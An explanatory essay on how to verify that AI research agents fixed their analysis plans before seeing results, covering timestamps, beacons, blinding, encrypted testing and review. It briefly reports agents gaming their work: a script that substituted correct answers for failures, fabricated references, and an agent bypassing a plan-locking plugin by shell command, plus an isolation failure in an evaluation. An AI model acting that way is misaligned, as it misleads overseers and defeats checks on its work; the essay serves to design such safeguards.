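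*Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* uses both hashes and timestamps. Its procedure is to hash each set of files, submit the hash to OpenTimestamps, deposit the files on OSF and download them again to check that they arrived intact, all before the main run. In one study, however, the OpenTimestamps proofs were made only after the run had started, so the evidence that the files predate the run comes from OSF's server time and the project's own records. In another, Bitcoin confirmed the proofs only after the run. For fast studies, a registry's immediate record of receipt may be more useful than Bitcoin's stronger but slower guarantee.

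In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied whether agents invent permissions or restrictions when they write notes for their successors. Chu wrote and hashed the analysis plan before starting any job on the test data, and describes the planned tests as "pre-specified". This term means that the plan came first but doesn't imply a public record, so it suits any study whose dates only the researchers can confirm. In a follow-up, two AI readers labelled the agents' notes, and Chu hashed the labels before testing how the notes affected the successors. If the order was as Chu describes, the outcomes couldn't have influenced the labels.

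Failed predictions can also be informal evidence that a plan came before the results, since someone writing a plan to fit known results would have little reason to include them. Chu's main planned test found no significant effect (p = 0.58). Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that agents would share fewer failures if their models came from different companies, but when the models already differed, changing the company made no consistent difference. One of Bronder's main predictions about the text adventure was also wrong. Readers have the most reason to want this evidence when every prediction succeeds, but in that case there is none.

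### Making the run depend on a later event

Researchers can prove the order by making the run use a random number that nobody could have known when they committed to the plan. Services called randomness beacons publish such numbers on a schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for instance, has run one that issues 512 random bits every minute. The procedure would be:

1. The plan names a beacon, a future time, and the random choices that the number will control.
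2. The researcher commits to the plan and waits for the timestamp, which arrives at 16:12.
3. At the time named in the plan, say 17:00, the beacon publishes its number, R.
4. The harness computes seed = hash(plan's hash + R) and uses the seed to make the study's random choices.
5. Readers recompute the seed and check that it produces the published random choices.

The plan existed by 16:12, and nobody could have computed the seed before 17:00, so the reported run must have come after the plan. Readers have to trust the beacon but not the researcher's clock. Including the plan's hash in the seed also ties the run to that particular plan.

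The beacon shows that the reported run came after the plan, but not that it was the first run. The documentation for *prereg* says that nothing, including a freeze, can prove the researcher didn't run the experiment first, and this is right about earlier, unreported runs.

How much this matters depends on what the random number controls. If it generates new data, such as simulated patients, any earlier runs were pilots and the reported run is a new test. If the data are fixed, the random number achieves very little. An agent could analyse the minimum-wage records at 13:00, freeze a plan at 14:00 and repeat the analysis after 17:00, and it would get the same estimate both times.

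Thomas and colleagues propose registering a study before the model it will test exists. This works for a similar reason, with the new model in place of the random number. *What Does a Harness Repair?* calls this a stronger standard than its own, because its freeze fixed the rules but didn't stop anyone from tuning the study to models that were already available.

A beacon would also strengthen commitments to secret seeds like those in Bronder's studies of tool output. A researcher who commits to a seed can't change it after the run, but could still try fifty seeds beforehand and commit to the one that worked best. If the final seed also depends on a public number released after the commitment, nobody can choose it.

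### How many plans there were

Suppose an agent writes 20 plans, each testing the effect of the wage rise on a different outcome, and the researcher publishes a salted commitment for each. Even if the wage rise affected none of the outcomes, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent tests at the 5% level will give a significant result. The researcher can then reveal a plan whose test was significant and never mention the others. The hash matches, the timestamp is genuine, and the plan did come before the run.

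A researcher can sometimes guarantee a correct prediction by committing to a separate plan for each possible outcome. If a study compares ten models, for example, the researcher can commit to ten plans that each predict a different winner.

Nobody can tell from the commitments alone whether a researcher timestamped several plans and published only one. Salted hashes look like random strings, and OpenTimestamps combines everyone's hashes before it publishes anything, so there is no public list of the plans a particular researcher has timestamped. To prevent this selection, a registry has to count plans as well as store them. It could show beside each published plan how many others the same person or organisation had filed for the same data, and it could require all of them to be made public eventually. Readers who knew a researcher had filed 20 plans could correct for all of them.

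OSF meets part of this requirement, because approved registrations eventually become public. But according to the documentation for *prereg*, an administrator can cancel a new registration before it takes effect, and OSF then deletes it. A registration takes effect when every administrator of the project approves it, or automatically after 48 hours. This loophole was fairly harmless when data took months to collect, but a researcher with an agent could file 20 plans, run them all within an hour and cancel the 19 that failed. OSF could close the loophole by publishing a count of cancelled registrations.

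Researchers can also keep their own list of plans and runs. When someone marks an old draft as withdrawn and gives a reason, *prereg* continues to list it, because otherwise the draft could disappear from the tool's report unnoticed. Bronder searched the project's whole repository for past runs and disclosed every one the search found. These are good habits, but they can't reveal a plan or run kept on another computer.

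A registry could number each person's plans and include the previous plan's hash in each new one. A researcher who revealed plan 14 would also reveal that 13 earlier plans exist. This works only if the registry can stop people from opening several accounts.

### What the agent already knew

A commitment fixes a plan's contents but doesn't show what its author had already seen. If an agent searches the data first, then freezes the analysis with the best result and runs it again, every hash and timestamp will still be valid.

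*prereg* makes it harder to misstate what anyone had seen, provided the project keeps a ledger of its runs. The tool uses the ledger to set a minimum access label, and the researcher can declare more exposure to the data but not less. A researcher can later relabel a run as having shown no outcomes, which may lower the minimum, but the freeze record then lists the run as relabelled. The ledger contains only what people and agents record in it, so if an agent reads the data with a separate script, that access may go unrecorded.

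A model may also have learned the results in training, and no log of the project's files would show this. One task in *What Does a Harness Repair?* used forecasting questions whose answers were known before the models were trained, so the training data may have included them.

If the data are created only after the plan is frozen and the model is trained, the agent can't have seen them before the plan was set. For older data, evidence that the agent hadn't seen them has to come from whoever controlled access to them.

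## Can data be kept from an agent until its plan is fixed?

People who control access to data have several ways to keep analysts from learning the results until the plan is final. In clinical trials and physics, they usually hide only the part of the data that would reveal the results, so analysts can still check for errors and missing values.

### Hiding the answer in trials and physics

In a blinded clinical trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat them know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. The statisticians can be blinded too. Under EMEA's *Statistical principles for clinical trials* (2006), a guideline from the European drug regulator, they review the data without comparing treatments and update the analysis plan if they find problems. They must finalise the plan before unblinding, when they learn who received what, and keep formal records of when they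 did each. The UK guidance in *Statistical Data Analysis* also calls for a final plan before unblinding.

Blind review removes one disadvantage of planning early by letting an agent adapt its plan to flaws in the data. For example, an agent could be shown the minimum-wage records but not which employers the rise affected. If it discovered that half the employers never reported part-time staff, it could choose a different outcome measure without learning anything about the effect of the rise.

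Physicists also hide results because they often know what answer to expect. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describe how Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in 1932. To calculate it, he needed the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and didn't learn the true value until he had finished the rest of the work.

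Klein and Roodman also quote a study of early measurements of the speed of light, which suggested that physicists may have kept looking for errors until their result was close to the accepted value, and then stopped. An agent that stops looking for bugs once its p-value is significant makes the same mistake. Small choices also add up. In one of Klein and Roodman's examples, a physicist applies ten selection rules to 2,500 events that contain no signal. If each rule favours the hoped-for result by an average of 1%, the physicist will see an apparent signal of about three standard deviations.

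The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, used two layers of secrecy. It measured how fast the magnetic axis of muons (heavier relatives of the electron) rotates in a magnetic field, and the result depended on the speed of a clock. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025) explains that physicists outside the collaboration changed the clock's frequency from its nominal 40 MHz to a secret value between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. Five teams then analysed the data, each with its own secret offset in the software, according to the *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026).

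After independent reviews, the teams switched to a common offset and compared their answers. The comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses, which the teams fixed before they learned the clock's frequency. The fixes changed the results by a few parts per billion, while the possible clock settings covered a range of 50,000 parts per billion, so nobody could tell whether a fix had moved the answer towards the expected value.

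Someone has to hold the information that is hidden from the analyst. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program generates and encrypts a random offset, and someone outside the collaboration holds the encrypted value until the physicists finish the analysis.

In 2015, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis in science (Stanford News, 2015). But blinding can hide surprises. Klein and Roodman describe a team that was searching for a very rare particle decay and concentrated on removing background noise. The decay turned out to be about a hundred times as common as an earlier experiment's limit had suggested, and the team could have seen it on the first day. Klein and Roodman suggest letting analysts explore part of the data freely to prevent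 this.

### Blinding an agent

A harness could blind an agent too, but a secret offset would often be the wrong method. Suppose the harness adds the same secret number to the change in employment at every employer affected by the wage rise. In a simple comparison of affected and unaffected employers, every estimate shifts by the same amount. An agent trying to match a published estimate couldn't tell when it had succeeded, but one looking for the largest fall in employment could still pick the analysis with the lowest estimate, because the offset doesn't change the order of the estimates.

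Shuffling the labels would work better. The harness would randomly reassign which employers count as affected and remove any column that reveals the real labels, such as the postcode. The agent could then write and debug its complete script without learning anything about the real effect from its estimates. Once the agent froze the script, the harness would restore the labels and run it once. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* (Baldwin, Pingault and colleagues, 2022) recommends a similar approach for human researchers, who can try out their analyses on a blinded dataset or on one without the outcome variables.

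### Recording who has seen the data

When researchers use existing data, a repository can record who has had access. *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout* proposes logging datasets the way libraries log loans, so that authors can show they registered their plan before they obtained the data. In the version that Baldwin and colleagues describe, the log records who took which data and when, and a preregistration links to every co-author's checkout history. Some data holders, such as the Twins Early Development Study, go further and require researchers to preregister before they can have the data.

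Many datasets have no such log, so researchers often have to certify their own ignorance. PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews registered reports independently of journals, publishes a level from 1 to 6 with each accepted study:

| Level | What the authors had seen when they submitted the plan |
|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing, because the data did not exist yet |
| 5 | Nothing, and they can prove it |
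| 4 | Nothing, by their own account |
| 3 | They had access to the data but say they had not looked |
| 2 | They say they had not looked at the key variables |
| 1 | They say they had not run the planned analyses on the key variables |

Studies at levels 1 and 2 usually need extra safeguards, such as a stricter significance threshold or a blinded analyst. The platform rejects plans from authors who already know how the planned analyses will turn out.

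A checkout log records only copies taken from the repository, so it misses files passed on by a colleague. Once someone has the data, they can also run any number of analyses. OpenSAFELY, a system for research on English patients' medical records, avoids both problems by never giving researchers the records. As the Bennett Institute's *The Past, Present and Future of OpenSAFELY* (2025) explains, researchers write their code using randomly generated dummy data, then submit it to run on the real records inside a secure data centre. They see only summary results, and at least two trained people check any output before it leaves. A public website lists every job, who requested it and when.

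OpenSAFELY's arrangement would suit an AI research agent well. It does not enforce a plan, because researchers can still revise their code after seeing a result and submit it again, but readers can see from the log how many jobs came before the published one. Readers have to trust the organisations that run the system to keep that log complete.

### How STAR works

*STAR* (Statistical Tests with Auditable Results; Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) was designed to remove the need to trust any one organisation. It appears to be the earliest system to use cryptography against p-hacking. The motivating example is MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 critical care patients that many groups have analysed. Its owners could have released 30,000 records for exploration and kept 10,000 for testing, but researchers would then have had to trust someone to run every test on those 10,000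 records, count the tests and correct for their number.

The simplest option is for a single trusted party to hold the data and run the tests. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues rejected this because everyone would have to trust that party to run each test correctly and report every p-value, with no way to check. If a drug company held the data on its own drug, for example, researchers might doubt that it would judge every hypothesis objectively.

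They also considered a secure processor, a chip that would decrypt the data in protected memory, run only approved tests and sign the results. Their objection was that people would then have to trust the chip and the machine around it instead. Another option was to split the data among several institutions that compute every test jointly, but this would have been too slow. STAR keeps the idea of splitting trust among institutions and gives them much less to compute:

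1. The data owner encrypts the held-back records and publishes the encrypted file, with a description of the columns. The owner splits the decryption key among servers at several institutions, so that none of them can decrypt anything alone.
2. The researcher calculates most of the test on the encrypted file. This is possible because STAR uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Anyone can combine the encrypted forms of 3 and 5 into an encrypted 8, for example, without learning any of the three numbers.
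3. Division is impractical with this kind of encryption, so the researcher calculates the top and bottom of the test statistic separately and sends both to the servers, still encrypted.
4. The servers jointly carry out the division and decrypt the answer. They add it to a public log, along with the type of test and its place in the sequence.
5. Anyone can use the log to check whether the result was significant, given all the tests before it.

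The correction in step 5 is α-investing, which works much like the LORD method in Sargsyan's harness. The dataset starts with an error budget, W. The threshold for the next test is:

threshold = W(1 − β) ÷ (1 + W(1 − β))

Here β is a setting between 0 and 1, and the threshold can never exceed the overall error target. A significant result adds a fixed amount to the budget. A non-significant one costs W(1 − β). In one example, β is 0.25, so a failed test uses up three quarters of the budget, while a success adds 0.0125:

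| Test | Budget before the test | Threshold | p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.036 | 0.0012 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.045 | 0.2331 | No |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.012 | 0.0049 | Yes |

A p-value of 0.03 would have been significant in the first test but not in the third.

STAR doesn't require a plan, because it corrects for every test. It could enforce one if the servers decrypted only the results of tests that matched a frozen plan.

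### What STAR assumes and what it costs

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues assume that researchers will do anything they can to learn about the data and avoid the correction. The records stay secret as long as at least one server follows the rules. If the servers also maintain the log, most of them must follow the rules. Every decryption needs all the servers, so one that refuses or goes offline can block every test.

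STAR's most restrictive assumption is that the data owner does not collude with the researchers. The owner has the unencrypted records and could privately run hundreds of tests, then tell a researcher which to submit. STAR therefore suits a hospital or statistics office that lets outsiders test hypotheses on its records. It can't help when a researcher puts their own files in an agent's folder, because the researcher is then the data owner.

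Test results also reveal some information about the data. With enough of them, a researcher might be able to guess whether another test would be significant before running it. STAR can reduce this leak by reporting only whether each result is significant.

The system supports four tests: Student's t-test, Pearson's correlation, the chi-squared test and the ANOVA F-test. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues cite a survey of 1,828 medical studies in which these made up more than 70% of the tests used. The system does not support regression with several control variables, which the minimum-wage study would probably need.

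In trials with datasets of up to 10,000 rows and three to five servers in various countries, encrypting a dataset took less than 32 minutes, and the owner had to do it only once. A test took between a few seconds and about nine minutes, several orders of magnitude slower than on unencrypted data. That is acceptable for a final test because the agent can explore the released records at full speed.

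The error budget may be a tighter limit than the running time. With the settings in the example, five failed tests in a row would leave so little of the budget that the sixth would need a p-value below about 0.00004. Even at nine minutes a test, a careless agent could run those five tests in 45 minutes and spoil the dataset for everyone else. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that the servers could limit how many tests each researcher runs per day.

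The encryption library used in their experiments could not split a decryption key, so they simulated that step with a single key. The running times are therefore estimates for a complete system, and the experiments did not test key splitting, which makes it unnecessary to trust any one institution.

### What developers have built since

Several companies now make secure processors that could do much of what STAR's designers considered in 2019. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes versions from Intel, AMD and ARM. These processors encrypt a program's memory so that even the computer's operating system can't read it. They can also produce an attestation report, a signed statement containing hashes of the code and data that the chip loaded. The original objection still applies, because readers have to trust the manufacturer.

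*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, which applies this technology to agents. Omega's report on each run covers the language model, the data, the rules for the agent, the user's input and the result. If the input included a frozen plan, a reader could verify which model received it and which data that model had. But each report covers only one run, so Omega would need something like STAR's public log to reveal any unpublished runs.

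Zero-knowledge proofs let a researcher prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, and they don't require a trusted chip. *CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for three kinds of statistical analysis in clinical research. The system can also prove to individual patients whether the analysis included their data. This could expose an agent that quietly dropped inconvenient patients, because it couldn't prove to them that they had been included.

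The proofs take a lot of computation. Comparing two groups of just 12 simulated patients took about 48 minutes of preparation on a machine with 16 virtual processors. The proofs also don't keep the data from the researcher, who can try many tests and prove the result of only the best one.

A test can be calculated correctly and still be the wrong one. Encryption can't solve this problem, but *StatWhy* (2024) describes a tool that helps. Programmers annotate their code with the conditions that a test requires, and the tool automatically checks the annotations. It can catch common errors, including some failures to correct for multiple comparisons.

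A data owner could also choose a holdout that favours a particular result. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a method, NoCherry, that could prevent this. The owner registers a salted hash of every record with several independent servers, and a randomness beacon then publishes a number that determines which records to select. NoCherry was designed for audits in which the owner reveals the selected records, but the same draw could select a holdout.

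An owner might register the same data several times, drawing a new random audit sample each time, and keep the sample they liked best. If 10 of 1,000 records are flawed and an auditor examines a random 100, the chance that the sample misses all 10 is 35%. An owner who secretly makes five draws has an 88% chance of getting at least one such sample. NoCherry prevents this by letting an owner register only once under a name agreed in advance, as long as at least one of the required servers is honest. The owner could still leave records out before registering the rest.

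### What a language model already knows

All these systems assume that an analyst who can't open a file doesn't know what is in it. A language model may have learned the contents during training. Karamuk and colleagues note that public test questions can get into training data, sometimes reworded so that a simple text search misses them. The same can happen with research data, in several ways:

- **The records.** The wine data that Sargsyan's isolated environment was meant to protect come with a popular Python library, so a model may have seen them many times.
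- **The published results.** Economists have discussed Card and Krueger's minimum-wage study for three decades. A model can know what they found without having seen the restaurant data.
- **Events.** A model that knows about the recession of 2020 could favour a forecasting method that copes well with one, even if the harness hides the figures, as it did with Shin's holdout.

Baldwin and colleagues warn that reading earlier studies of a dataset can bias a human researcher's choice of analysis. A language model may have been trained on most of those studies, many more than the few a person may have read.

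Suppose earlier researchers tested 20 independent outcomes in a public dataset and published only the significant ones, although the treatment had affected none of them. An agent can recall a published outcome, register it as its only hypothesis and test it once on the sealed file. The result will be significant again because the data are the same. The agent's false-positive rate is therefore 64%, the chance that at least one of 20 tests is significant at the 5% level, even though the agent never opened the file and the log contains a single test.

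Prior knowledge is harmless when it comes from records other than those used in the test. If the owners of MIMIC-III had never released the 10,000 held-back records or any results from them, an agent that had memorised the other 30,000 could still be tested fairly on the 10,000. It would be taking an idea from one sample and testing it on another, as scientists normally do.

Researchers can test whether a model has memorised a dataset by giving it the first few rows of the file and asking for the next ones. If it reproduces them correctly, the file was probably in its training data, though a model that fails the test may still have learned a published finding from the data. Disguising the column names makes a dataset harder to recognise, but it also removes information the agent needs to choose sensible controls. A researcher can truthfully certify to PCI Registered Reports that they haven't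 seen the data, but they usually can't certify that the model wasn't trained on it.

### Data that the model cannot have learned

More reliable remedies depend on dates:

| Remedy | Why the model can't have learned the data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use an older model | Its training ended before the data existed | The training date may be uncertain |
| Collect new data | They did not exist during training | Someone must pay for them and guard them |
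| Register before the data exist | Nobody has them yet | The researcher has to wait |

The cheapest method is to use an older model, trained before the data became available. This works with data that already exist. But the developer's stated training date may be approximate, and later rounds of training may have added newer material. The harness also has to block web searches, or the agent could look up the results. An older model is likely to be worse at analysis, and its developer may no longer offer it.

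Models with downloadable weights, the numbers that training produces, allow a stronger check. If someone timestamped a hash of the weights in March, that version of the model can't have learned data first recorded in June. An attestation report like Omega's could then show that the agent used those weights. If a commercial model's weights are secret, readers have to trust the developer about when they were fixed, unless the developer publishes a hash.

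Researchers can use the latest model if they collect new data, because the model can't have been trained on them. A survey company could question a new sample of people and release the answers only after the agent had frozen its plan. Until then, the company would have to keep the answers off any computer the agent could reach. Software isolation alone may not be enough, since it failed in an OpenAI evaluation of agents in July 2026, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR.

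An agent can't see data that don't exist yet. The next-model protocol uses this principle for studies of language models, and it can work for other subjects too. If a government has announced a minimum-wage rise for January, a researcher can timestamp the agent's plan and code in December and run the code when the employment figures come out. The timestamp predates the wage rise, which shows that neither the agent nor the researcher could have known its effect, so readers don't have to trust either of them or the model's developer. Waiting for the data can take months, and this approach can't answer questions about past events, such as New Jersey's wage rise in 1992.

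## Who reviews an agent's plan, and how may it be changed?

A locked analysis plan needs a rule for how it may be changed, and someone has to judge the changes as well as the plan. For example, code that an agent froze in December can fail when new employment figures arrive in March, because the statistics office may have renamed a column or stopped publishing one region's figures. If the lock forbade every change, the study would end there. The rule must still limit which changes are allowed, or the lock would offer no protection.

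### Repairs, forced departures and better ideas

Some changes are repairs that make the code match the plan. Ding and Feng made one when they corrected the order of the settings in their locked code. Events force other changes, as when a region stops reporting or a company retires a model halfway through a study. The rest are optional improvements, such as a more suitable comparison group that the agent thought of only later.

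Even correct repairs inflate the false-positive rate if the agent looks for bugs only after a null result. Suppose the first analysis has the usual 5% rate, and that when the first result is null, the repaired version is significant 2% of the time. The overall rate is 5% + (95% × 2%), or 6.9%. If the agent does all its bug-checking before it sees any result, the rate stays at 5%.

Lakens bases his defence of preregistration on severe tests, and his *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) discusses five reasons for deviating: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violated assumptions, and evidence against an auxiliary hypothesis (a background assumption, such as that a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to). He says a deviation can make a test less or more severe, and can also make the conclusion more valid.

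Dropping a region after seeing that it spoils the result makes a test less severe, because a false claim gets an extra chance to pass. A test becomes more severe when the researcher adds a correction for multiple tests that was missing from the plan. Sometimes a researcher has to accept a slightly less severe test to get a valid answer. Keeping to a plan with an invalid test, such as Sargsyan's original t-test, would be much worse than departing from it.

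### A ledger of what the author had seen

How a change to the plan affects the severity of a test depends heavily on what the author knew when making it. The tool *prereg* therefore requires every amendment to state which plan or earlier amendment it changes, which sections it replaces or adds, the reason for the change, and what the author had seen by then. Small deviations can go in the project's log, but a new hypothesis, criterion or experiment needs an amendment.

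If the project keeps a ledger of its runs, the ledger sets a minimum for this last entry, as it does for a new plan:

| Most that the ledger records anyone seeing | Least the author must admit to |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing run |
| A description of the data, or their structure | No results seen |
| Outcomes | Results seen |

Any recorded run also raises the minimum to "results not opened", unless the run is labelled as containing no outcomes. A query that counts usable records can have this label, since researchers often need the count to write the plan. The tool does not freeze an amendment that has a blank field. It accepts amendments made after the results, but marks them "written after results were seen".

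The minimum is crude, because one ledger at the top of a repository covers every plan inside it. Once an agent has opened the results of one experiment, all its later plans in that repository start at "results seen", even for unrelated experiments. An agent that keeps hundreds of studies in one repository would soon give them all the same uninformative label. A separate ledger for each study would solve that, but readers would then have to trust that an agent working on one study hadn't read the results of another.

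The tool also has a plugin for the coding agent Claude Code that blocks edits to a frozen plan and tells the agent to write a log entry or an amendment instead. An agent can bypass the block by changing the file with a shell command, but the plugin reports the mismatch afterwards.

### One plan, amended before and after the results

Suppose an agent freezes a plan at 14:00 to test whether the minimum-wage rise changed total employment, and then amends it three times:

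| Time | What happens | Minimum label |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | A count of missing values shows that half the employers never reported part-time staff. Amendment 1 changes the outcome to full-time employment. | No results seen |
| 14:30 | The agent runs the analysis and gets p = 0.11. | |
| 14:40 | The agent finds that one region's records appear twice. Amendment 2 removes the duplicates, and p falls to 0.04. | Results seen |
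| 14:50 | The agent notices a larger change among teenagers. Amendment 3 adds a test on them, with p = 0.01. | Results seen |

Amendment 1 makes the answer more valid and costs no severity, because the agent knew nothing about the effect. The analysis remains confirmatory.

Amendment 2 corrects a real error, so its estimate is better. But the agent found the error after a null result and might not have looked for it after a significant one. The paper should give both p-values, and the harness can ensure this by running the frozen version alongside any later one. A second reviewer could also look for errors that would move the result in the opposite direction.

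Amendment 3 has the same label as Amendment 2, but it adds a new question prompted by the data rather than correcting anything. The result is therefore exploratory, and the agent should test it on next year's figures.

A harness could accept changes like Amendment 1 automatically if its ledger is complete. The labels don't distinguish Amendment 2 from Amendment 3, so someone has to read the reasons given for each.

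### The changes in one study

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, October 2026) is an example of full disclosure. The study measured how far language models revise a probability after reading one new sentence, and whether they revise it less when the sentence begins "Someone said that". Jhang practised on 30 pairs of statements and kept up to 240 others for the formal tests. A single hash covered the plan, prompts, materials and code for running the models and reading their answers. Changing any of these altered the hash and meant repeating the practice run.

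| When | Main changes | What Jhang had seen |
|---|---|---|
| After the first practice run | New rules for reading answers; no items about race, ethnicity, nationality or religion; one model setup and its hypothesis dropped | Formatting failures and refusals, but no probabilities |
| After a later practice run | A larger sample | Practice results |
| After the formal run began | A failed connection to the server no longer voided a session | Errors from the run in progress |
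| Before the final analysis of four added setups | A fix to the count of missing data | Estimates for three of the four |

The first change was well worth making. Under the new reading rule, the software could read 100% of one model's first answers in the formal tests, up from 77% under the old rule, and 98.9% of another's, up from 58%. Using practice results to choose the sample size was harmless because the formal tests used different statements. After changing the rule on failed connections, Jhang reran both the practice and formal tests for the affected model and left the earlier results out of the analysis.

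The last change is the most awkward. To check that the analysis program worked, Jhang ran it before freezing the analysis, and the output included estimates for the three finished setups. According to Jhang, the only later change corrected a step that had counted unplanned setups as missing. The hypotheses, thresholds and estimation method came unchanged from the original study, so Jhang had little left to adjust after the early look. On the *prereg* scale, this freeze would still count as "results seen". Testing the program on the practice data or invented answers would have avoided the problem.

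Jhang did not deposit the plan in a public registry, so readers have to trust the reported order of events. Another language model did review the plan before it was frozen.

### Three human gates

People can't review everything that agents produce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work on optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas, which Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate would take them months to review fully. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns that agents can also repeat the same systematic errors at scale, while AI adds to the pressure on peer review.

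One response is to keep people for a few important decisions. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a system named HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research). A language model suggests questions, criticises designs and drafts the paper, while fixed code prepares the data and runs the estimates. The system stops for a person's decision at three gates:

1. **Question.** The person chooses the research question before seeing any estimates.
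2. **Identification.** The person approves the identification strategy, the argument for reading an estimate as cause and effect, before seeing the final estimates.
3. **Publication.** The person decides whether the finished study may go out.

Zhu and colleagues describe the gates as preregistration built into the workflow. They argue that researchers find voluntary commitments hard to keep, whereas skipping a gate takes deliberate effort. The comparison fits the first two gates, although they don't by themselves give outsiders a dated public plan. It doesn't fit the third, where the person has seen the results and could refuse a study because its finding is null, which registered reports rule out. HLER documents each refusal, so publishing those records would let readers check for such refusals.

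The experiment compared 100 runs of HLER with 100 runs that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had no gates and let the model write the data and estimation code. Three experts judged the results:

| | HLER | No gates or fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible with the data | 83% | 37% |
| Credible identification | 65% | 31% |
| Text consistent with the estimates | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

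The last row makes HLER look better than it should. Its identification was not credible in 35% of runs, yet only 16% counted as failures, because Zhu and colleagues counted a justified refusal to publish as a success. So at least 19 runs with poor identification were not counted as failures. If the person at the gate refused all 19, the failure rate among the remaining studies was at least 16 in 81, or about 20%. Stopping bad studies is useful, but the other system had no way to refuse one. The experts weren't told which system had produced each study, but a record that ended in a human refusal would have revealed it.

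A smaller experiment separated the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code, with 20 runs in each group. When the code was fixed, 4 of 20 runs failed with gates and 7 of 20 failed without them, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.48, Fisher's exact test). When the code was not fixed, 9 of 20 failed with gates and 14 of 20 without. The gates probably help, but the groups are too small to show how much.

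Neither experiment tested whether the gates prevent p-hacking. The most common main fault in the system without gates was invented references or other fabrications (21 of 72 failures), which preregistration doesn't address. To test the preregistration claim, Zhu and colleagues would need to run both systems on data with no real effects and count the false positives.

### Models as judges of proposals

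A model could replace the reviewer at the first gate if it could recognise a good proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and models then had to pick which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time and the worst 41%, while guessing would score 50%. Experienced researchers would score an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents' abilities. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

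Before any discussion, researchers' preferences agreed with their colleagues' only 53% of the time. The human figure of 77% covers only pairs of proposals that a researcher had discussed with a colleague, judged with strong confidence, and scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. One person's quick approval of an ordinary plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan is good.

Baig and colleagues also found biases in the models that would matter in plan review. Swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A model with this bias might approve a plan because it does what the user asked, even when the request itself is flawed.

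A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

Models do better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts a fixed AI research problem and a computing budget, and let them design one experiment after another. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing of the best human attempts (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). But a reviewer of a preregistration must judge the plan before there are any results, which is closer to what the first benchmark measures.

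Neither benchmark tests whether a model can find a specific gap in a plan, such as a missing exclusion rule. That is a narrower task than judging which research is worth doing, and models may be better at it.

### Agents that checked one another's work

In the largest trial of agents as reviewers, the agents reviewed finished studies. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a preprint by Ahmad and colleagues in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing and reviewing research. One laboratory's agents founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

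Referees that read only a paper's text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. Such referees would be poorly suited to judging amendments to a plan. They could hardly tell a hidden weakness from an admitted one, so an agent that disclosed a change would fare no better than one that hid it.

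Agents did much better when they ran or read the code. One editor examined the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found that the code in each differed seriously from what the submission claimed. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. In another exercise, an agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The referees had rated the severity of each problem from the text alone, and their ratings proved only a rough guide. The main conclusion did not hold in 77 of the 156 cases rated major and 24 of the 120 rated minor.

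Adding reviewers helps less if they share blind spots, as many of these agents did because they ran on the same families of models. The text-only referees missed 5 of 16 flaws (31%). At that rate, three independent reviewers would all miss a given flaw about 3% of the time, but three with identical blind spots would all miss it 31% of the time. A plan's reviewer should at least come from a different company than the agent that wrote it.

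These results also suggest sending the reviewing agent a plan that includes the complete script. The reviewer can then run the script on thousands of simulated datasets with no effect and count the significant results. That check would have exposed Sargsyan's faulty t-test before the lock, without any judgement about the prose. The reviewer could then add an effect of known size to the data and see how often the script detects it.

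### Plans that software can read

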